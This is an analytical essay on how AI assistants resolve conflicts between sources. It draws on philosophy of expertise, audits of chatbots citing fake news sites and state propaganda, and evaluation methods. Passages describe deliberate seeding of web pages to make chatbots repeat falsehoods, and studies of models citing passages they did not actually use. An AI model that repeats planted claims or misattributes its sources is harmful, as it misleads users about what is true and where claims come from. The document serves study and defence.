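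The source's name should matter less in such a test, because the model can read the whole argument. Loi separates claims that a reader can check directly, such as a mathematical proof, from testimony, which the reader must partly take on trust. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a pavement that may be more slippery at night because sprinklers run then. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, knowing the time of day doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is slippery. Similarly, an expert's standing is useful because experts tend to have good arguments, and it matters less once you can assess the argument yourself. A model can use basic chemistry to reject the claim that water is alkaline, whoever makes it. But it can't work out from two web pages how a full stomach responds to a glass of water, so it still needs to know which source to trust on that question.

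### The case for deferring completely

Some philosophers think an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons about the subject, not merely outweigh them. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Her own experience suggests that Einstein was wrong, but he had already taken that sort of experience into account. If she weighs it against his judgement, she counts it twice and will probably end up further from the truth.

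This helps explain why it would be strange for eight wellness articles to outweigh a hospital group, even if none of the articles were copied. The claim that water dilutes stomach acid is common, and the group's medical reviewers have very likely heard and rejected it. The articles contain little that the reviewers didn't already consider, so the articles should count for less than the simple formula suggests.

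Grundmann's argument works only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that several answers are equally reasonable. These conditions don't always hold for retrieved documents. The museum's visitors, for instance, have evidence that the author of the old page lacked, so their reports should count in full.

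The obvious objection is that experts sometimes say absurd things. Lackey argues that if a physician told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, a patient who had set aside all her own reasons could not refuse. Grundmann replies that the patient sets aside only her amateur medical reasons. She can still use other knowledge, for example that a person can't swallow so many pills. But he doesn't think that sounding absurd is enough to discredit an expert, because some claims that sound absurd are true. For example, if you lengthen a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it will hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round.

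Grundmann's view remains controversial, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what duties people would have towards experts if it is wrong. For retrieval, the difficulty of identifying experts may matter more. Grundmann accepts that complete deference requires good reasons to think the source is an expert, but a model often has only a domain name and a confident tone to go on. That evidence usually justifies giving a source a lot of weight, but only occasionally justifies disregarding the others.

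### The case against deferring to institutions

Schuster and colleagues think that trusting institutions is generally good, but they say no ranking of sources is perfect for every context. One reason is that industries can lobby or capture institutions, so that a regulator ends up serving the companies it should control. The best response is to trust a captured institution less on the subjects where it has been compromised, rather than treat every source equally. Anonymous websites have interests too, and those are harder to discover. However, someone has to notice the capture before correcting for it, and an institution may keep its good reputation for years before that happens.

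Institutions can also be wrong in good faith, and several can make the same mistake. If five health agencies repeat one review of the evidence, their agreement is worth little more than that review. New evidence can correct such errors, but not if the model always sides with the more trusted source. A new trial with a sound method should be able to challenge a ten-year-old guideline, even if the trial's authors are unknown.

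Another objection is that the less trusted source may have direct knowledge. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions tend to reproduce inequalities of race and gender, so on these subjects someone from a marginalised group may be more credible than the official account that drowns them out. Grundmann's own theory allows for similar cases. If a physician tells a patient in severe pain that she isn't in pain, based on a brain scan, the patient should believe herself because she has a better way of knowing.

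A model should give people's accounts extra weight on what they experienced directly, but not on everything related to it. Suppose a water company reports that a town's supply is safe, while residents write that their water is brown. The residents are the better source on the water's colour, but they can't see whether it contains lead. The company may have measured the lead, but it has an interest in the result. A model should report both accounts and look for an independent test. It should also take into account that anyone can pretend to be a resident online, which makes it riskier to give witnesses more weight.

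The last objection is that whoever writes the trust order for a widely used assistant influences what millions of people believe. Loi warns against a "Platonic" approach, in which a central authority approves sources and viewpoints, and prefers a "Liberal" one, with open rules that people can dispute and revise. He proposes that a rule is acceptable if nobody who wants to keep shared inquiry honest and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. This test is vague, and people who distrust public health agencies would probably disagree with Loi about what counts as reasonable.

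Still, avoiding an explicit ranking of sources wouldn't remove the power to favor some over others. Loi points out that ignoring sources is also a policy with consequences, and a model without instructions will follow whatever preferences it picked up in training. If the ranking is published, outsiders can at least see what they are objecting to.

### Choosing a trust order

Weighting sources by reliability is better in principle, because it can account for how many sources agree, whether they copied each other, the topic and the date. But someone has to estimate each source's reliability, and a model that does this while answering may do it badly. Weighting is also easier to manipulate, since publishing eight pages that look independent takes far less effort than changing a hospital's website. A strict order, in which the most trusted source always wins, avoids both problems and is easier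 to audit, but it fails whenever that source is wrong.

A sensible compromise for a medical assistant is to rank sources in a strict order, with exceptions that the deployer writes down in advance. The assistant would follow the approved guideline unless it found newer evidence, the question fell outside the guideline's subject, or the guideline's publisher had a stake in the answer. In those cases it would tell the clinician about the disagreement and leave the decision to them. For lower-stakes uses, algorithms can estimate how reliable each source is, since an occasional wrong estimate does less harm.

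A deployer or user can choose how to rank sources, and the model should respect that choice on matters that are theirs to decide. If a user wants answers only from a particular newspaper or religious authority, the model can report what that source says, clearly attributed, without endorsing it. But people may rank highest the sources that already agree with them, so the model should still mention strong contrary evidence when a mistake could hurt someone.

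The coffee machine maker can likewise put its manual first on what each button does. But the regulator's recall notice should override the manual on the part that overheats, because the manual predates the recall and the regulator probably has test results or accident reports that the manual's writers never saw.

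## Why does following the better source matter for safety?

Following the wrong source becomes a safety problem when the subject is medicine, money or an election, and more so when somebody has planted the error deliberately. A wrong date for the start of a television season does little harm. Anyone can publish a page, and retrieval selects pages for relevance. The model then merges what it finds into one fluent answer, so the reader doesn't see that the sources disagreed. The reader acts on that answer, or an agent (a system that takes actions itself) acts without a reader. A good safeguard at any of these steps can prevent the harm.

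### From a false page to a bad decision

It takes little effort to look authoritative. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a poll by an outfit called Median as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum, then deleted the post when the poll turned out to be bogus. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), a 21-year-old recent graduate was behind Median. Bass presumably had advisers who know the local pollsters, whereas a retrieval system may have only a name and a web page.

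By June 2024, fake local news sites outnumbered real American newspaper sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had counted at least 1,265 partisan sites posing as independent local outlets, according to *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024). Nobody can stop such sites without deciding who may publish, so most safeguards have to come after publication.

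Retrieval then has to pick the false or slanted page. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, into a network of such sites. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan. A ranker that scores relevance will tend to choose the Beacon for a question about McCann's policies, since the site covers nothing else. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it put McCann first and cited the Beacon. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. But Huo (2026) reports in NPR's own article, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. The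 two companies got different results from searching much the same web, so a well-designed retrieval system can avoid picking such pages.

Following the better source is harder when nobody reliable has written about the subject, which researchers call a data void. In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. ChatGPT probably had no better source to follow, because newspapers don't report that someone isn't a hot dog eating champion. In a data void, the safe behaviour is to say that only one unconfirmed source supports the claim, or to abstain.

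The next step, merging, can remove the signs that would have made a reader suspicious. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Ranking *Le Point* highly in a trust order would have made this answer worse, because Meta AI had the claim's provenance, or true origin, wrong.

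ChatGPT handled a similar problem better. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that no audited data supported them. A reader can tell from this answer that the claim is doubtful and why.

The startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, about things such as prices and specifications. Someone who read only one chatbot's confident answer would have had no warning of the conflict. Product.ai sells checks of product claims, so it has an interest in a high figure.

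Checking the citations doesn't always help readers. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and they sometimes cited copies of an article rather than the original. Those tools are now old, but a link to a copy still leads readers to judge the wrong publisher.

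According to the British consumer group Which?, about one in five people always or often rely on AI for medical advice, and one in six for financial advice. Asking a second time may help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again.

An agent may act on false information before anyone can question it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, although Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The test shows that most of these models would spend money based on a bad page, though it measures gullibility more than how they handle conflicts between sources.

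Asking the user before acting, as in OpenAI's bill-paying example, helps only if the agent also shows what made the purchase doubtful. If the agent just asks "Buy the boots for £40?", the user has no reason to stop, because they can't see that the shop's web address differs from that of the brand's official site.

### Recent audits of chatbots and search summaries

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard supplied the stories, and NPR published the results at the end of August. The researchers asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that took the story for granted, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR also collected the first page of results from four search engines, along with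 the AI summaries that three of them displayed. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing, and reached the right conclusion.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. The AI summaries did so less often, but still in most cases overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, DuckDuckGo's did so less often, and Bing's usually did not. Bing's result is based on at most 14 summaries, because it displayed one for fewer than half of the questions.

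To compare the AI tools with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, so it passed if even one did not. Chatbots failed less often than search engines even by this lenient standard, while AI summaries failed more often. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of the safety argument, since the chatbots often did work that a reader of search results would have to do alone. However, NewsGuard had already fact-checked all the stories, and chatbots may do worse on a falsehood that nobody has examined yet. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. The second objection has some merit, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures when it calculated how often the tools debunked the stories.

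NewsGuard's analysts published their audit of chatbots' election answers in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 81 of 168 answers (48.2%), ranging from 7 of 24 answers for Grok to 17 of 24 for ChatGPT. Only one answer described a cited site as partisan, and in 13 answers a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

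The prompts concerned sites the analysts already knew about, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. It also measures citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can describe its candidate's housing plan accurately. The main harm is that readers can't discount a source for bias if they don't know it is partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks published much more often in that period, which suggests that publishing more helps a site get into answers. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

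Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, tested chatbots' shopping advice in two rounds in September 2026 and published the results in November. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. Among the 6,795 answers, it found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. It counted as risky shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a fraudster could later take over. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*.

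About 9% of all answers included a site that Podqi considered risky. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without a warning and 9% advised against it. So roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky site. The problem was worse for small brands and for questions about regional shops. Perplexity described one unrelated site as the official Stüssy store and vouched for its goods. TechSpot describes clones of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. The clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details.

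Podqi's figures also change quickly. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Podqi wrote the questions itself and didn't measure how many real shoppers clicked on a bad link. It also sells a service that brands would want more if the problem looked serious.

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about circulating claims just before publishing their fact checks. They asked the same questions again afterwards, when a better source existed. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. All the models that had mistaken a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window for a real one answered correctly once the fact check was out. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real after the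 fact check was published, while Grok and a third Gemini model used it and answered correctly.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from its count. Most of the errors were about images and videos, which test how well a model interprets visual material as well as how it judges sources. OpenAI and Google complained that Full Fact had used their developer channels rather than the consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. These objections weaken the test as a guide to what users see today, but they matter less for the before-and-after comparison, which used the same channel both times.

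None of these four audits was about health, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. The consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions, including some about health and diet, and its experts found some of the advice inaccurate or risky. But overall accuracy scores don't show whether a tool relied on a bad page or misread a good one.

### Citing a weak source and siding with it

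A count of partisan citations doesn't show that a model sided with a weaker source against a better one. A model can cite a weak source for good reasons, such as explaining where a rumour began, and it can repeat a false claim without citing anyone. An auditor has to know that the model had both sources and that they disagreed. Podqi's test comes a little closer, because a brand's own website is usually the authority on which shops are official, but the chatbots may never have retrieved that website.

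In its answer about the Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT mentioned Chinese state media to cast doubt on the numbers. In another NewsGuard audit, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot also advanced the claim and cited AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites. A simple count of state-linked citations could treat ChatGPT's answer the same as DeepSeek's, even though only DeepSeek used state media to support the claim.

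NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or some stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would leave Claude with more state-aligned pages and less to refute them with. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

A clearer conflict arose in June 2025, when a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux, whose flights were in question, said on its website that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. But the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had promoted the story, and chatbots repeated it as fact. NewsGuard, which reported the case, had rated *The Telegraph* 75 out of 100 and News.com.au 100.

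So a model that ranked sources by NewsGuard's own scores would probably have been wrong too. Cargolux had an interest in denying the story, but it was the better source on this question because it had direct knowledge from its flight data, which the newspapers lacked. Its single notice was outnumbered by many articles that repeated one another.

### Deliberately seeded falsehoods

Everything so far could happen by accident or through ordinary propaganda aimed at people. More worryingly, somebody might publish false pages mainly so that chatbots will repeat them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard says a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda (not the newspaper in Hovland and Weiss's experiment) does this. The tactic is attractive because a chatbot can pass on an obscure propaganda site's claims to people who never visit it,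 and because many pages repeating one claim can look like independent confirmation.

Whether the Pravda network succeeds is less clear. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four chatbots and found little evidence that Russian outlets had influenced them in this way. 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly while flagging them as unverified or disputed. This suggests that flooding the web with falsehoods isn't enough when good sources cover the same subject, though it is consistent with NewsGuard's claim about what the network is trying to do.

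The danger is greater in data voids, where reliable information is scarce. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that propaganda gets into chatbots' answers by exploiting these gaps. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR describes, also indicates that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Someone planting false claims is therefore most likely to succeed with an obscure or very recent subject. The most direct remedy is for a trustworthy source to publish on it, as Full Fact's corrections suggest, but that takes time, and until then no reliable source contradicts the false claim.

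Web search seems to have made this trade-off sharper. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's yearly audits, the share of chatbot answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots gained live web search and their refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that debunked the falsehood must therefore also have risen, from about 51% to 65%.

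Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad a refusal is. NewsGuard often counts refusals as failures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, and that the gap came mainly from refusals on subjects sensitive to Beijing. Censorship is bad for other reasons, but a chatbot that refuses to answer hasn't passed on the falsehood, so for this argument a refusal should count as a less serious failure than repeating the falsehood.

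### Conflicts inside a closed collection

Many assistants answer only from an organisation's own documents. Outsiders can't publish there, which removes most of the risk of seeding, but honest mistakes can still cause harm. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers nurses' questions from the official drug list and from a wiki that staff can edit. The list's maximum dose of a painkiller for elderly patients was lowered last year, but a wiki page from 2022 still gives the old one.

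A nurse asks how much of the drug an 80-year-old can have after a hip operation. The wiki page discusses exactly that situation, while the drug list has only a table row, so a ranker that scores relevance could easily put the wiki first. If the assistant then clearly states the old dose, the nurse has no reason to think that the documents disagree. She may also trust the answer more than a web search, because everything in the collection belongs to the hospital. If the assistant also drafts prescriptions, the old dose could end up in one.

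A hospital can break this chain more easily than anyone can on the open web, because it knows which document is official, when each page last changed and who wrote it. It can delete the 2022 page, attach a date and status to every passage, or have the assistant check each dose against the drug list before answering. Somebody has to do this work, though, because no search engine or outside fact-checker will catch the old page. Outside auditors also can't test a hospital's assistant the way they test ChatGPT, so there is less public evidence about how often such failures happen.

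The official document can also be wrong. Imagine a pharmacist wrote on the wiki this morning that a new supplier's vials are twice as concentrated as the old ones. The drug list still gives the dose in millilitres for the old vials, so a nurse who followed it would give twice the intended amount. An assistant that always preferred the drug list would hide the warning. The assistant should show the nurse both documents and tell her to check with the pharmacy before giving the drug.

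## How is it tested whether an answer follows the more trusted source?

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its assistant prefers the official drug list to the staff wiki. To measure the effect of a source's standing, an evaluator has to change only that standing and hold everything else fixed. Counting how often the answers agree with the list isn't enough, because the assistant may agree for other reasons. The list may have come first in the prompt, the model may have learned the dose in training, or the wiki page may be badly written.

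### Building a fair pair of documents

An evaluator can start with two documents that differ only in one fact, such as whether the maximum daily dose of a drug is 40 mg or 60 mg. The drug should be invented, like everything in the tests by Schuster and colleagues, so that the model can't answer from memory. They started from 373 fictional entities and altered one attribute at a time, for example by moving a budget up or down by as much as 20%, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. One of the researchers checked every altered value by hand. The team presented the facts in tables because a model might otherwise favour the better-written text.

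The evaluator then runs each pair without source names, with "official drug list" on one document and "staff wiki" on the other, and with the names swapped. Each version should appear in both orders, because if the trusted document always came first, the evaluator would mistake some of the effect of order for trust. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. On average, the models were right 82.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

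Models also need a way to decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the right response when neither value has a source name, but only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above 50%, and two gave it 0.2%.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests the hospital's assistant on 100 pairs of documents, and the assistant always picks one of the two doses. It gives document A's dose in 70 pairs when A carries the official label, in 62 when neither document has a label, and in 55 when B carries the official label.

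The assistant follows the official list 70% of the time when A carries the official label, but this figure is misleading because the assistant favours A's dose even without the label. It chose A's dose in 62 pairs with no label, perhaps because A always had the lower dose and the model tends to be cautious. When B carries the label, the assistant gives the official dose in just 45 pairs, so moving the label from A to B reduces the number of pairs in which it chooses A's dose by only 15. Over both arrangements, it gives the official dose 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored labels completely.

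The 15 is also a net figure. If 15 answers moved with the label and none moved against it, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 8 to 22. If 25 moved with it and 10 against it, the interval widens to about 4 to 26. Because the interval depends on this split, the evaluator should publish the individual changes as well as the totals. Both intervals are wide because 100 pairs are rather few.

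### Knowing the better source and using it

It would be simpler to ask the model which source it trusts more, but the reply is a poor guide to its behaviour. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped these records and measured how far the model's choices moved. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record. These are some of the results on their 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

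| Model | Identifies the better record | Shift in choices when the records are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't define a right answer here, but the formula p/(1 − p) gives the better record a factor of 7 and the other a factor of 1. A model that must choose with no other evidence should therefore always side with the better record, which gives a shift of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did this. GPT-5.4 identified the better record every time but almost ignored it.

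### Four things to measure

A full test should measure how often the model adopts the trusted claim, how often it rightly departs from a trusted source that is wrong, how often it discloses the conflict, and how often it abstains. The first measure alone rewards a model for following the trusted source even when it shouldn't. Suppose the official document is right on 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, a second document, such as a newer notice from the pharmacy, gives good reason to doubt it.

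| | Assistant that always defers | Assistant that weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the official claim | 100 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Adopts it when it is right | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Departs from it when it is wrong | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gives the right answer | 80 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The deferential assistant looks better in the first row, even though it gives more than twice as many wrong doses. The 20 questions must include evidence against the official document, because otherwise a model could depart from it only by luck.

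The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, then counting how often the model changes its answer with and without good reason. A model that has only become easier to persuade will score high on both counts. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) already uses matched versions of each question, with correct, irrelevant, misleading or no added context. In one of its examples, the small model Qwen3-4B adopted a wrong answer from a fluent search snippet even after training in selective trust.

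Testing only with wrong sources is misleading too. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a single "verified source" note backing a wrong answer overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. That figure doesn't measure how much deferring to such notes helps when the source is right.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and added sentences such as "A subject expert chose option X". Accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant filler sentence, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 84.9% when the expert was right. If those rates held, an expert who was right more than about 36% of the time would have made the models more accurate overall than the filler sentence did, so the drop to 30.0% doesn't show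 that deferring was a bad policy.

Ravikiran and Vohra also separate cases where a hint changed the model's answer from ordinary mistakes. Across four kinds of source, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong option named in the hint in 21.4% of cases. The rate was 10.1% among questions it had answered correctly without the hint, so a test without that baseline would have made the effect look roughly twice as large.

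Disclosure of a conflict is harder to score, because an answer can mention the conflict without helping the reader. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a model acting as judge marks a conflict as identified if the agent acknowledges it at all, even with incomplete attribution. The bad answer about water with meals ("Some experts say... while others warn") would pass. An evaluator should also record whether the answer tells the reader which source made which claim.

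A model's abstention rate alone doesn't show whether it abstains on the right questions. Han and colleagues tested this by ranking each model's answers by confidence, keeping the top 75%, 50% or 25%, and checking whether accuracy improved. When the only page supplied was wrong, keeping the most confident quarter lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average.

They then built a score that also subtracts an estimate of how likely the answer is to be confidently wrong. At the same 25% level, accuracy was 33.4 points higher than with confidence alone. But they trained the estimator separately for each arrangement of right and wrong pages, and in real use the arrangement isn't known. A version meant to work across arrangements did no better than chance when the only page was wrong.

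### Scoring long answers with ConflictScore

A long answer can handle one disagreement well and hide another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, therefore score it claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into small factual claims and labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims that are conflicted. The second, CS-R, averages this ratio over all claims:

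contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. In the researchers' example, 4 of 6 claims are conflicted, which gives a CS-C of 0.67, and the CS-R is 0.38. Partial support counts as support, so a sentence can count as supported by every document if it covers both sides, but not if it covers only one.

To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets, 1,280 of which had a real conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93.5% of the claims correctly. It identified 90% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 98% of the other claims. The researchers inspected 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the datasets. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

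They then had three models write short reports on 100 disputed topics from conflicting web pages. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini had a CS-C of 0.513, where lower is better. The score was 0.504 when the prompt asked it to hedge and consider all perspectives, and 0.502 when the prompt gave detailed rules about attributing claims. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules worsened the score from 0.539 to 0.558.

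These results may partly reflect a flaw in the metric. A good answer should often present both sides, as in "A reports X; B reports Y". Liu and colleagues point out that the splitting step may turn such a report into two one-sided claims, which both count as conflicted even though the report is balanced.

ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally trustworthy. Suppose nine copied wellness articles contradict one hospital page. A model that repeats the hospital's claim gets a ratio of 0.9, and a model that repeats the articles' claim gets 0.1. CS-R therefore rewards repeating the majority's claim, even when its sources are poor. The metric is useful for finding disagreements that a report has hidden, but it can't show whether the model followed the better source.

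It seems to work better as a warning. Liu and colleagues fed the detected conflicts back to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and had it answer again on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. In one failure they describe, the model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and abandoned the right answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal, because several official-looking documents contradicted it.

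### Did the answer use the source it cites?

A model can give an answer that agrees with a trusted source, and cite that source, without having used it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 120 questions it had already answered from memory. When they added a passage that agreed with the remembered answer, the model gave that answer 119 times, which doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory. When they edited the passage to name a different answer, the model gave the passage's answer 75 times, its remembered answer 37 times, and neither 8 times.

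For 113 of these questions, complete results were available under further conditions. Shuffling the words of the conflicting passage cut the share of answers that followed it from 64% to 32%. The condition closest to a conflict between two documents put evidence for both answers in the prompt. There, the model gave the remembered answer 65% of the time and the new one 7%. This result strongly supports using invented entities.

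Yu and colleagues also measured how much the model's internal activity changed between the agreeing and conflicting passages. The size of the change predicted whether the model would follow the passage, with a score of 0.960 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simpler method of comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers scored higher, at 0.992.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, extended the editing method to answers with citations. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the old value instead of the new one, it had relied on memory rather than the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as to the others.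 The usual automatic check, in which another model judges whether a passage supports the claim, could not distinguish claims from memory from those based on the passages, with an average score of 0.514 on the same scale.

The rates depend on how the passages are edited. For one Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. At first they edited the passages but not the titles, so a page titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the original date. Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

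In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's value and the one it had learned in training, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The original scoring had no category for these answers and excluded them as undetermined, though they may be the best ones for a reader.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested which source a model cited, not what it claimed. They copied four words of the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker, but after the edit it cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still there. On three collections of Wikipedia-based questions, 9–15% of citations moved to the edited passage. The researchers call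 these citations unfaithful, which seems a little strong, since the edited passage now contains part of the claim. But the result shows that matching words can make a model stop citing a better source.

The study's controls are worth copying. In another version of the test, the words were planted in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The answers then cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, but the figure was 100% without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

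All three methods could help with conflicts between documents, though none was designed for them. The hospital's evaluator could change the dose in one document at a time. If the answer cites the drug list but changes only when the wiki changes, the assistant is citing the wrong source.

### How well the results carry over to real use

Forced-choice tests are easy to run and score, but they don't show how a model would answer a nurse in full sentences, where it could qualify a claim or report the doses from both sources. Schuster and colleagues also allowed no step-by-step reasoning, and Ravikiran and Vohra switched off extended reasoning where they could. Models that reason before answering may compare sources more carefully, or they may produce more convincing justifications for the answer they would have given anyway.

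Schuster and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the two options instead of written answers. This detects small effects that written answers can miss. If a label raises the probability of A's dose from 60% to 70% in every pair, the measure shows a 10-point effect, but a model that always writes the likelier answer would give the same answers with or without the label. Probabilities are therefore good for detecting a preference, while written answers show how it affects users. Developers of closed models often don't reveal the probabilities, so outsiders usually have to count answers.

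When a program or model does the scoring, people should check a sample of the scores, as was done for CONFLICTS. They should also check whether the errors mostly go in one direction, because such errors don't cancel out in a larger sample. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, the majority vote of three annotators agreed with the automatic labels 83% of the time, but 18 of the 20 disagreements went in the same direction.

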